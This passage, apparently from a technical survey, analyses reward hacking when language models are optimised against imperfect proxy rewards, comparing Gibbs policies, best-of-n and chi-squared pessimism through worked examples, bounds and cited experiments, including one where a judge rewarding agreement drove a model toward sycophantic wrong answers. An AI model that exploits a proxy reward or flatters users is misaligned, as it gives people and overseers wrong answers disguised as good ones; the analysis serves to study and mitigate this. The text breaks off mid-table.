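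The curve can have more than one turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that it is either monotone or has exactly one, for any bounded true reward and a class of methods that includes Gibbs policies and best-of-n. This is too general, because it fails when we add a fourth response with a reference probability of one in a billion, a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 1. True reward still peaks near t = 1.24 and falls below −1.9 by t = 4.5, but recovers to 0.99 by t = 10. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful result for best-of-n: the curve has no more turning points than a plot of average true reward against proxy rank.

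### Why reference-policy statistics predict a small gap

At t = 0, the identities involve only averages over the reference policy, which a developer can estimate before any optimisation. The target's true reward initially rises at the rate Var_ref(r*) = 0.0936, and the true reward of the proxy's Gibbs policy rises at the rate Cov_ref(r*, r̂) = 0.0831. Extrapolating both rates linearly gives a predicted gap of 0.0105t. A second-order forecast adds the next Taylor term, 0.0046t².

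| t | Actual gap | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.031 | 0.073 |

The first-order forecast is too low by a factor of 3.6 at t = 1 and 63 at t = 3, and the second-order forecast is not much better.

The forecasts fail because they weight each response by its reference probability, which is 0.001 for C. The Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(3t), which is about 20 at t = 1 and 8,100 at t = 3. A polynomial in t with small coefficients cannot match that growth for long. General bounds based on the variance of the reward error must also allow for this change in weights, which can be more extreme when the errors are unbounded.

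In practice the forecast could be even worse, because the developer would have to estimate the covariances from samples. There is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 reference responses contains no C. The two rewards then agree on every sampled response, so the predicted gap is zero at every t.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same kind of breakdown in a traffic simulation. The optimised policy stops cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do, so the correlation between proxy and true reward in human driving is weak evidence of how the two are related under this policy.

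*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation with a real language model. A 27B model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. Only the correct answer and the user's answer were allowed, so the researchers could compute the Gibbs policy exactly from the model's probabilities. The proxy was a judge model instructed to reward agreement with the user. The error rate was 3.1% for the original model and 37.7% for the Gibbs policy at t = 4.

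The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with true scores on the answers they labelled. Drawing those answers from the original model barely helped, because 97% of the draws were correct, and the error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels. When they drew from a distribution designed to cover rare answers that optimisation might favour, the same number of labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

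Reference-policy statistics can still help predict the direction of a change. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

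Shapira and colleagues construct an example showing that stronger optimisation can reverse even the direction of the change. Every agreeing response scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If those few are rare enough, a weak tilt increases agreement, but a strong one concentrates probability on the high-scoring corrections. The forecast here predicts harm where strong optimisation would help, which is the opposite of the error for A, B and C.

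### Best-of-n with the same proxy

Best-of-n returns A only if all n draws are A, which has probability 0.9^n. It returns C if at least one draw is C, with probability 1 − 0.999^n. Otherwise it returns B. Its expected true reward is therefore

(0.999^n − 0.9^n) − 2(1 − 0.999^n) = 3(0.999^n) − 0.9^n − 2.

| n | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.097 |
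| 10 | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.621 |
| 34 | 93.9% | 3.3% | 0.872 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.714 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | −0.897 |

Going from n to n + 1 draws changes the value by

0.1(0.9^n) − 0.003(0.999^n).

The first term is the gain when all the earlier draws were A and the new one has a higher proxy reward. The second is the extra loss of 3 when the new draw is C and none of the earlier ones was. The gain is larger up to n = 33 and the loss is larger from n = 34, so the peak is at n = 34. From n = 358 onwards, best-of-n is worse than the reference policy. Gui and colleagues derive a general version of this formula, with one such term for each step up or down in true reward along the proxy ranking.

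The covariance identity also applies to best-of-n. When there are no ties, best-of-n is a Gibbs policy for the reward log u, where u is the fraction of reference responses that score lower. If n is treated as continuous, true reward therefore peaks where its covariance with log u, under the best-of-n policy, reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for the best-of-n peak.

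### Ranks against magnitudes

The highest value that best-of-n reaches is more than four times the highest that the Gibbs policy reaches. At these two peaks, the probability of the bad answer is about the same, 3.3% for best-of-n and 3.2% for the Gibbs policy. The difference comes from the good answer, which best-of-n returns 94% of the time and the Gibbs policy 27%.

The Gibbs policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores. C leads A by three points and B leads A by one, so when the policy multiplies the odds of B against A by some factor, it multiplies the odds of C against A by the cube of that factor. It cannot make B common without making C far more common too. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so C's two-point lead over B has the same effect as a lead of 0.01. Thirty-four draws nearly always include a B and rarely include a C.

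This is consistent with the Gibbs policy's optimality, which concerns proxy reward. Best-of-34 has a KL divergence of 2.13 nats from the reference policy. The usual formula gives 2.56, an overestimate because of ties. A Gibbs policy with the same KL divergence has t = 2.31.

| Policy at 2.13 nats | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy, t = 2.31 | 1.39 | −0.35 |
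| Best-of-34 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

At equal KL, the Gibbs policy achieves more proxy reward than best-of-n, but it does so by returning C about a third of the time. The divergence from best-of-n to the Gibbs policy is then t times the difference in expected proxy reward, by an identity that Mroueh uses, and here it equals 0.80 nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* found less than 0.01 nats in its numerical checks, so the near-equivalence of the two methods there does not extend to every reward.

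The methods also respond differently to rescaling the proxy. Doubling every score lowers the Gibbs policy's true reward at t = 1 from 0.193 to −0.037 but leaves best-of-n unchanged. The Gibbs policy's maximum true reward is still 0.202, now reached at half the tilt strength, so a developer can undo the doubling by adjusting λ.

No value of λ can correct a change in the relative spacing of the scores. Suppose the proxy still ranks C above B but by a smaller margin.

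| Proxy rewards of A, B and C | Peak true reward, Gibbs policy | t at that peak | Peak true reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.202 | 1.24 | 0.872 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.686 | 4.09 | 0.872 |
| 0, 1, 1.01 | 0.966 | 10.2 | 0.872 |

In the last row the Gibbs policy does better. It can make A very unlikely while hardly changing the odds of C against B, whereas best-of-n still selects C whenever it appears in the sample. Ignoring the size of proxy-reward differences therefore helps when the proxy's worst errors are large overestimates, and hurts when they give the wrong response only a small lead.

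Replacing the raw scores with percentiles also gives roughly the last row. The fractions of reference responses scoring no higher than A, B and C are 0.900, 0.999 and 1.000, so their distances from A's are in the ratio 0 to 1 to 1.01. Khalaf and colleagues convert proxy scores to percentiles before their analysis and say that this loses little generality. It loses none for best-of-n, but it can change the peak for a Gibbs policy from 0.202 to 0.966. Their result that a variant of best-of-n closely matches the Gibbs policy therefore applies to percentile scores, not to raw ones.

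Real reward models may not separate the two methods so sharply. When Aouad and colleagues fitted their law for the amount of training data to both methods, using noiseless labels, the R² values for the two methods differed by at most 0.002 at each of three proxy sizes. The peaks therefore grow with data in much the same way, although R² does not measure whether they are equally high. A pool of 8,192 responses would also usually miss an overrated response much rarer than one in 10,000, and the Gibbs weights apply only to responses in the pool.

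## What the variance of the reward error can bound

The forecasts for the three-response example failed because optimisation made C, the rare overrated response, common. Several bounds allow for such changes, using the variance of the reward error e = r̂ − r* or a related measure of its spread. These bounds limit different losses and rely on different assumptions about rare responses.

### The regularised gap as an average of variances

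Take the proxy's Gibbs policy π_t, with the true reward's Gibbs policy π_t* as the target. The regularised gap is then λ KL(π_t ‖ π_t*). To relate it to the reward error, connect the two rewards by a path:

r_s = r* + s e, for s from 0 to 1.

The path starts at the true reward and ends at the proxy. Each reward on it has a Gibbs policy at tilt strength t, and E_s and Var_s denote averages and variances under that policy. Let A(s) = log E_ref[exp(t r_s)]. Differentiating twice gives

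A′(s) = t E_s[e] and A″(s) = t² Var_s(e).

For any response, the logarithm of the ratio between π_t and π_t* is t e − A(1) + A(0). Averaging it over π_t and then integrating by parts gives

KL(π_t ‖ π_t*) = A′(1) − A(1) + A(0) = ∫₀¹ s A″(s) ds.

Multiplying by λ = 1/t gives the exact result

regularised gap = t ∫₀¹ s Var_s(e) ds.

Dandapanthula and colleagues derive the same formula with the path running the other way. When the tilt is weak, every policy on the path is close to the reference policy, so Var_s(e) is close to Var_ref(e). The integral of s from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so

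regularised gap ≈ (t/2) Var_ref(e).

In the three-response example, the error is 5 for C and zero for A and B, so its variance under the reference policy is 0.025.

| t | Exact regularised gap | Weak-tilt estimate | Error variance, true-reward Gibbs policy | Error variance, proxy's Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.0125 | 0.0029 | 0.42 |
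| 2 | 0.88 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 3.97 |

The estimate is 12% too low at t = 0.1, but too low by a factor of 5 at t = 1 and 35 at t = 2. At t = 2 the variance grows about 14,000-fold along the path, and the factor s in the integral gives most weight to the proxy's end of the path. The estimate isn't a lower bound either, because the exact gap levels off at 3 as t grows, while the estimate keeps rising and passes 3 at t = 240.

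Dandapanthula and colleagues turn the formula into an upper bound by multiplying the weak-tilt estimate by a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all responses and all policies on the path, of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Their theorem also allows a different distribution in place of the reference policy. In the example, the bound is 0.0017, 0.21 and 4.95 at the three values of t.

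If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does every reward on the path, and the ratio bounds in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* apply to every policy along it. Each Var_s(e) is then between exp(−t) and exp(t) times Var_ref(e), so the weak-tilt estimate is correct to within a factor of exp(t), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.2. For rewards with a range of R, the factor is exp(tR). The error variance under the reference policy is therefore guaranteed to be a good guide to the regularised gap only when λ is at least comparable to the range of the rewards.

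A different bound uses errors on the optimised policy's own responses. Suppose the proxy never underestimates the true reward, so that e ≥ 0. The average squared error E_s[e²] then rises along the path, because its derivative is t Cov_s(e², e), which cannot be negative. Replacing every variance by the average squared error at the proxy's end gives

regularised gap ≤ (t/2) E_{π_t}[e²].

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) contains this argument, and *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same bound with twice the constant. Algorithms of this kind add a bonus to the estimated reward so that the estimate is never too low. The example meets the condition without a bonus, and the bound at t = 1 is 0.21, three times the exact gap.

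Developers who can obtain true scores for the optimised policy's responses do not need a bound, because the gap also equals

E_{π_t}[e] + λ log E_{π_t}[exp(−t e)].

This is a special case of the training loss that Zhang and Zhang (2026) proposed in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. They note that a variance approximates their loss well when the spread of the KL-adjusted rewards is small relative to λ. For the proxy's Gibbs policy, that spread is the spread of the reward errors. The errors in the example span 5 points, so the approximation is reasonable at λ = 10 and poor at λ = 1.

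### Why the value gap shrinks more slowly

The same path gives the value gap against π_t*. True reward changes along it at the rate t Cov_s(r*, e), so

value gap = −t ∫₀¹ Cov_s(r*, e) ds ≈ −t Cov_ref(r*, e) for weak tilts.

In the example this approximation is 0.0105t, the same as the earlier first-order forecast. Both gaps start out proportional to t, but they depend differently on the size of the errors. If the errors are small and a better reward model halves them all, the value gap roughly halves, while the regularised gap falls to about a quarter.

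The difference arises because π_t* maximises the regularised objective, so a small change of policy in any direction has no first-order effect on that objective. But π_t* does not maximise true reward alone, so such a change can raise or lower true reward in proportion to its size. In the regularised gap, this first-order change is offset by the penalty term, which is λ times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences.

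This explains why learning to a given regularised gap takes fewer samples. If m labelled samples reduce typical errors to the order of 1/√m, the regularised gap is of order t/m and the value gap can be of order 1/√m. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, reaching a small regularised gap ε takes at least on the order of

min(t/ε, 1/ε²)

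samples, multiplied by the logarithm of the effective number of candidate reward functions. The first term is the smaller one only when ε is below λ. The faster rate therefore helps only with gaps smaller than the temperature, and the advantage disappears as λ approaches zero.

A small regularised gap does limit the value gap, but through a square root. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a quantity with range R differs between two policies by at most R√(KL/2). Applied to true reward under π_t and π_t*, this gives

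|value gap| ≤ R √(t × regularised gap / 2).

At t = 1 in the example, the right-hand side is 0.55 and the actual value gap is 0.037.

### The chi-squared bound

A policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy equals its gain in proxy reward minus the shift in mean error, E_π[e] − E_ref[e]. If the proxy gain exceeds an upper bound on this shift, true reward must therefore increase.

Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under π to its reference probability. The average of w − 1 under the reference policy is zero, so the shift equals E_ref[(w − 1)(e − E_ref[e])]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

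|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ √Var_ref(e) · √χ²,

where χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from π to the reference policy. Aminian and colleagues use χ² + 1 as their measure of coverage. The bound holds for any policy, however a developer obtained it, as long as the variance and the divergence are finite and π gives no response that the reference policy cannot give.

In the example at t = 2, the mean error shifts by 0.986 and the bound is 0.997. The bound is this close because Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when the error is a linear function of w, and here the error and w are both concentrated on C. The bound works here, unlike the forecasts, because χ² includes the optimised policy's weight on C. But as with the forecasts, a developer who estimated either factor from a small sample would probably miss C and get a bound far too low.

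*Correlated Proxies* expresses the idea through the correlation ρ between the two rewards under the reference policy. Let G and Ĝ be the gains in true and proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (1/ρ) [Ĝ − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²].

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation ρ:

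G ≥ ρĜ − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − Ĝ²).

The true reward, in standard units, is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy gain accounts for Ĝ² of the chi-squared divergence, which leaves χ² − Ĝ² to act on the remainder. In the three-response example at t = 1, the true gain is 0.096. The earlier bound guarantees at least 0.082, and Liu and colleagues' bound gives exactly 0.096. With three responses, only two true rewards have the required correlation, apart from changes of mean and scale, and the example uses the one with the lower true gain.

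With more possible responses, even a high correlation between proxy and true reward guarantees a gain only at small KL divergences from the reference policy. If the proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference policy, the worst-case gain in true reward from their Gibbs policy is positive only up to 1.4 nats for ρ = 0.9 and up to 2.8 nats for ρ = 0.99. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n to 10 nats.

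*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses the same inequality to bound the true reward lost by optimising the proxy. Suppose a developer picks the policy with the highest proxy reward among those with χ² at most C. Its true reward is at most 2σ√C below the highest true reward in that set, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The factor of 2 is there because the proxy may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the one with the highest true reward.

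This bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Wang constructs two situations that a learner cannot tell apart without checking true outcomes, and a different policy is better in each. In one of them, the learner's expected loss against the better of the two policies is at least σ√C/(2√2), no matter how much proxy data it has. The upper bound is 5.7 times this lower bound. The construction requires σ√(1 + C) ≤ 1/2, so it covers strong optimisation only when the errors are very small on average.

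*Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising √χ² instead of KL. A response that the policy has made 1,000 times as likely contributes log 1,000 = 6.9 to the average that defines KL, but 999 to the one that defines χ². In the paper's language-model experiment, the best χ² penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty and 16.37 for the reference policy. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five random seeds, so this is weak evidence for switching penalties.

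### The square-root bound

A stronger assumption about the error gives a bound that depends on KL. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number a,

log E_ref[exp(a(e − E_ref[e]))] ≤ a²σ²/2.

For a normal distribution, this is an equality when σ is the standard deviation. In general, the condition requires the tails to be no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The derivation of the Gibbs policy showed that no policy's penalised reward exceeds λ log Z. Applying that result to the reward e − E_ref[e] at tilt strength a > 0 gives, for every policy π,

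a(E_π[e] − E_ref[e]) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + a²σ²/2.

Dividing by a and choosing a = √(2 KL)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ√(2 KL).

Mroueh's √KL bound on reward comes from the same transport argument, which limits how far a change of policy can move an average. For somewhat heavier, roughly exponential tails, Mroueh adds a term c·KL to the bound, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With still heavier tails, a small KL no longer guarantees a small shift in the average.

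An error confined to an interval of width M is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this to bound the shift in the mean error by M√(KL/2), and notes that the bound can be loose. Once the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, the bound is greater than M and adds nothing, since the mean error cannot shift by more than M anyway.

For a Gibbs policy, one can restate the square-root bound in terms of temperature. Suppose the proxy reward is also sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, with parameter τ. Since log Z is at least t E_ref[r̂], the KL divergence is at most t times the gain in proxy reward, and that gain is at most τ√(2 KL). It follows that √(2 KL) ≤ 2tτ, and the shift in mean error is at most

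2tστ = 2στ/λ.

Halving the temperature therefore doubles the bound. If the error and the proxy are jointly normal, the actual shift is t Cov_ref(e, r̂), which can be as large as tστ. The bound is therefore at most twice as large as it needs to be to cover the jointly normal case.

The parameter σ is never smaller than the standard deviation and can be much larger. In the three-response example, the standard deviation is 0.158, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 1.34. If C were a million times rarer, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of 1,000, while σ would fall only to 0.78. An error on one very rare response hardly affects the variance but keeps σ at a substantial fraction of the error's size. A sample of ordinary responses therefore gives little information about σ.

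| t | KL (nats) | Actual shift in mean error | Chi-squared bound | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 | 0.0052 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 4.78 | 3.681 | 3.682 | 4.16 |

The chi-squared bound is the better one in every row.

Mroueh uses a related inequality to explain why true reward falls. The gain in true reward is at most the gain in proxy reward minus

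λ log E_{π_t*}[exp(t(e − E_ref[e]))],

a term that measures how much the proxy overrates responses from the true reward's Gibbs policy. If this term is at least δ KL(π_t* ‖ π_ref) for some δ > 0, the true gain is at most a multiple of √KL minus a multiple of KL, which resembles the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the two KL terms belong to different policies and the growth of the overrating is an assumption. Rearranging the inequality also shows that it only expresses the fact that the regularised gap cannot be negative. The amount by which it overstates the true gain is exactly that gap, which is 0.88 in the example at t = 2, where true reward has in fact fallen by 0.13.

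### The two bounds at the same KL

The ranking reverses when the proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation τ. The Gibbs policy then moves their mean up by tτ² without changing their spread. Its KL divergence is t²τ²/2 and its chi-squared divergence is exp(t²τ²) − 1, so

χ² = exp(2 KL) − 1.

| KL (nats) | Chi-squared bound (standard deviations of the error) | Square-root bound (multiples of σ) |
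|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.5 |

The chi-squared and sub-Gaussian bounds nearly agree at small KL, where χ² is about 2 KL. At 10 nats the chi-squared bound allows a shift of 22,000 standard deviations, which is correct but useless for most purposes. The error that attains it is proportional to w − 1, where w is the density ratio of the optimised policy to the reference policy, so it grows exponentially with the proxy score. This error is almost constant over ordinary responses, and half of its average under the optimised policy comes from responses that the policy gives about four times in a million. A sub-Gaussian error cannot have a tail this heavy, and an error between fixed limits can shift this far only if its standard deviation is tiny compared with its range.

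Best-of-n has a much smaller chi-squared divergence than this Gibbs policy at the same KL, because it never makes a response more than n times as likely. Mroueh bounds the best-of-n divergence by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about n/2 for large n. At a KL of 10 nats, n is about 60,000, so the chi-squared bound on the shift in mean error is 173 standard deviations.

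## Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n may find no good response if n is too small, and will probably find a badly overrated one if n is too large. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved upper and lower bounds on the loss and designed a selection rule whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Later work used a different measure of quality and reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n.

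### A limit on every method

Huang and colleagues measure the proxy's quality by its mean squared error on ordinary responses:

ε² = E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²].

Both rewards lie between 0 and R. The loss is the value gap against a target policy μ, which can be any policy the developer would like to match. How hard μ is to match depends on how rare its responses are under the reference policy, which they measure by the coverage coefficient

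C_μ = E_μ[μ(y)/π_ref(y)].

The coefficient C_μ is the chi-squared divergence from μ to the reference policy, plus 1, and it is small when the reference policy covers μ's responses well. If μ always gives a response that the reference policy produces one time in 50, then C_μ = 50.

No method can guarantee a value gap much below ε√C_μ. For any way of choosing a response and any achievable coefficient C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues construct a true reward and a proxy with mean squared error at most ε², and a target with coefficient at most C, for which the gap is at least ε√C/4. The proxy scores every response equally, so it can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. A method that moves far from the reference policy can do worse than that policy, because the true reward can be low on the responses the method favours, while one that stays close can rarely give the responses whose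 true reward is high.

### How the best-of-n bound depends on n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that the value gap against μ is at most a constant times

R C_μ log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

once n is at least a constant times C_μ log(R/ε). The first part, the sampling term, covers the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the target's responses. The second, the error term, covers the risk of choosing an overrated response.

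The sampling term comes from a comparison with rejection sampling, a procedure for imitating μ using draws from the reference policy. Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under μ to its reference probability, and choose a cap M. Accept each draw with probability w/M, or with certainty if w is above M, and return the first accepted draw. This has two sources of error:

- Responses with w above M come out less often than they should. Since the average of w under μ is C_μ, these responses have a total probability of at most C_μ/M under μ.
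- All n draws may fail. Each succeeds with probability of about 1/M, so this happens with probability of about exp(−n/M).

Setting M = n/log(R/ε) makes the chance of failure about ε/R and the lost probability at most C_μ log(R/ε)/n. Each unit of lost probability lowers the true reward by at most R, which gives the sampling term. Rejection sampling requires μ, which is unavailable to best-of-n. But best-of-n picks the response with the highest proxy score from the same n draws, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the rejection sampler's.

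True reward and proxy reward differ by the error term. By the same argument as for the chi-squared bound, the average error under any policy π is at most ε√C_π in absolute value, and C_π is at most n for best-of-n.

To find the best n, write A = R C_μ log(R/ε). The derivative of A/n + ε√n is zero when A/n² = ε/(2√n), so

n = (2A/ε)^(2/3).

At this n the sum is 3A/n, or about 1.9 A^(1/3) ε^(2/3). The bound therefore falls only as ε^(2/3), while the limit for all methods falls as ε. Reducing the reward model's error tenfold lowers the best-of-n bound by a factor of 4.6, or slightly less once the logarithm is included. The table sets R = 1, C_μ = 10 and every unspecified constant to 1.

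| ε | Best n | Best-of-n bound | ε√C_μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 440 | 0.31 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 2,700 | 0.078 | 0.0032 |
| 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.018 | 0.00032 |

### Are the bounds tight?

Huang and colleagues prove that the error term is tight in the worst case. One of their constructions, which resembles the three-response example, has an ordinary response with true reward 0, a good one with true reward 1, and a bad one with a reference probability of 1/(2n) that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy overrates the bad response by the smaller of ε√n and 1. Because the response is rare, this adds at most ε²/2 to the mean squared error. But n draws include it at least 39% of the time, and best-of-n then returns it, so the expected loss is at least 0.39 ε√n when ε√n is below 1.

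A second construction shows that the sampling term is also tight, up to logarithmic factors. Response i (i = 1, 2, 3, ...) has reference probability 3/4^i and, up to some large i, target probability 1/2^i, so the density ratio doubles at each step. The average ratio C_μ grows only in proportion to the number of steps, while the largest ratio grows exponentially. With n draws, no method can reproduce the part of the target where the ratio exceeds n, and that part has probability of order 1/n. The loss is therefore about 1/n for small n and can be about ε√n for large n. The two are equal at n = ε^(−2/3), where each is ε^(2/3).

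Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n cannot reach the ε√C_μ rate even if the developer knows ε and C_μ. This is right in the worst case, but the hard problem in their theorem can differ for each n, so the theorem does not show that there is a single problem on which every n does badly.

The loss on a single problem can grow differently from ε√n. Suppose the reward model errs on only one response, which has probability p under the reference policy. While n is well below 1/p, best-of-n returns that response with probability about np, so the loss grows linearly in n and stays well below the ε√n bound. It approaches the bound only when n is around 1/p. The bound is an upper envelope of the loss curves for many possible problems, and ε alone does not determine how far below it a particular curve lies.

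The example with responses A, B and C shows the difference. The target here always returns B, the good answer, so its density ratio is 10.1 on B and zero elsewhere. This allows a sharper sampling term, R exp(−n/10.1) with R = 3, as explained below. The root mean squared error ε is 0.158.

| n | Sampling term | Error term | Sum | Actual value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.38 |
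| 34 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.90 |

With the constants again set to 1, the sum is between 2.6 and 8 times the actual gap. It is smallest at n = 31, close to the true optimum of 34, although other constants would move this minimum.

The sharper term is available whenever the largest density ratio, C_max, is not too large. Rejection sampling with the cap M = C_max loses nothing to the cap, so only the chance that every draw fails remains. The bound becomes a constant times

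R exp(−n/C_max) + ε√n.

Setting n = C_max log(R/ε) gives a gap of order ε√(C_max log(R/ε)). Best-of-n therefore achieves the faster rate in ε, but with C_max in place of C_μ, and for Gibbs policies C_max can be exponentially larger than C_μ.

C_μ and C_max are equal when the true reward is binary, with each answer either right or wrong. The natural target is then the reference policy restricted to correct answers. This policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the reference policy is right 5% of the time, both coefficients are 20, and well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal.

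### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-n, n determines both how widely the method searches and how strongly it exploits the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It aims at the policy that maximises

E_π[r̂] − (γ/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where γ is the penalty weight (β in their notation). To find that policy, let w now be its density ratio. The objective is the reference-policy average of w r̂ − (γ/2)(w − 1)², subject to w averaging 1 and never being negative. Setting the derivative to zero gives

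w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/γ),

where the cut-off c makes the average of w equal to 1. Responses scoring below c get no probability. Above c, the weight rises in a straight line with the proxy score, whereas in a Gibbs policy it rises exponentially.

The method samples from this policy approximately, in three steps.

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score them, and find the cut-off at which their weights average 1. This takes little more than sorting the scores.
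2. Draw n more responses and consider them in turn. Accept each with probability w/M, where M = (R − c)/γ is the largest possible weight, and return the first accepted response.
3. If all n fail, return one more draw from the reference policy.

A larger n makes the cut-off more accurate and failure less likely, but it does not change the target policy, so extra draws bring the output closer to that policy rather than to the highest proxy score. The largest weight is at most R/γ + 1, so on the order of R/γ draws, times a logarithmic factor, are enough.

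That fixed policy has a guarantee that takes only a few lines to derive. Call the policy π and its coefficient C_π. Because π maximises the penalised objective, its proxy reward is below the target's by at most (γ/2)(C_μ − C_π). Converting proxy reward to true reward costs at most ε√C_μ for the target and ε√C_π for π. Hence

value gap ≤ ε√C_μ + (γ/2) C_μ + [ε√C_π − (γ/2) C_π].

The bracket is at most ε²/(2γ) for every C_π, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. Choosing γ = ε/√C_μ gives a bound of 2ε√C_μ, which is within a factor of 8 of the limit for all methods. The full theorem gives a bound of the same form, with unspecified constants, for every sufficiently large n.

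Reaching this rate takes on the order of R√C_μ/ε draws, ignoring logarithms. Best-of-n needs only about ε^(−2/3) draws to reach its own slower rate. Huang and colleagues show that the extra draws are unavoidable, since any method with fewer than about 1/ε draws can have a gap of order 1/n.

Even with the guarantee, true reward can fall as n grows. As they note, a run that starts out better than the bound can get worse, but not worse than the bound. The penalty weight also needs tuning. In the three-response example, the exact chi-squared policy reaches a true reward of 0.912 at γ = 0.102, compared with 0.872 for the best n. But at γ = 0.002 it returns only C, and its true reward is −2.

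### Why a KL penalty lacks the guarantee

The same derivation for a Gibbs policy π_t replaces the bracket with

ε√C_{π_t} − λ KL(π_t ‖ π_ref).

KL regularisation has no comparable limit, because the coefficient of a Gibbs policy can grow exponentially with its KL divergence, as it does when proxy scores are normally distributed. The KL penalty then grows too slowly to offset the possible error. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the KL-regularised policy can miss the ε√C_μ rate at every temperature.

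We can see how this happens by changing the three-response example so that C appears once in a million draws, a thousand times less often than before, and has a proxy reward of 8 instead of 3. A gains the probability that C loses. The root mean squared error is now only 0.01, and the guarantee limits the chi-squared policy's gap to 0.064 against the target that always returns B.

| Method | Setting | Value gap; target: always B |
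|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy | best temperature, λ = 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Chi-squared policy | γ = 0.0031 | 0.007 |
| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 0.0003 |

As in the original example, the Gibbs policy puts most of its probability on C before it can make B common. If we make C rarer still and raise its proxy reward by 2 points for each tenfold drop in its probability, the error ε tends to zero, but the best true reward of the Gibbs policy stays near 0.25. A small mean squared error therefore guarantees little about a Gibbs policy, even at its best temperature, unless the size of the proxy scores is also limited.

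Huang and colleagues raise a second, practical objection to KL regularisation. The density ratio of a Gibbs policy can be as large as exp(R/λ), so rejection sampling from it can take that many draws, or about 22,000 when R = 1 and λ = 0.1. Under a chi-squared penalty with γ = 0.1, the ratio is at most 11 for the same R.

### Tests with real reward models

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They used five reference policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsets of them. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct.

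The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, for the smallest reward model (OASST) and the largest (ArmoRM). Best-of-n uses n = 8,192, and pessimism uses the same budget with the best γ.

| Policy and task | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
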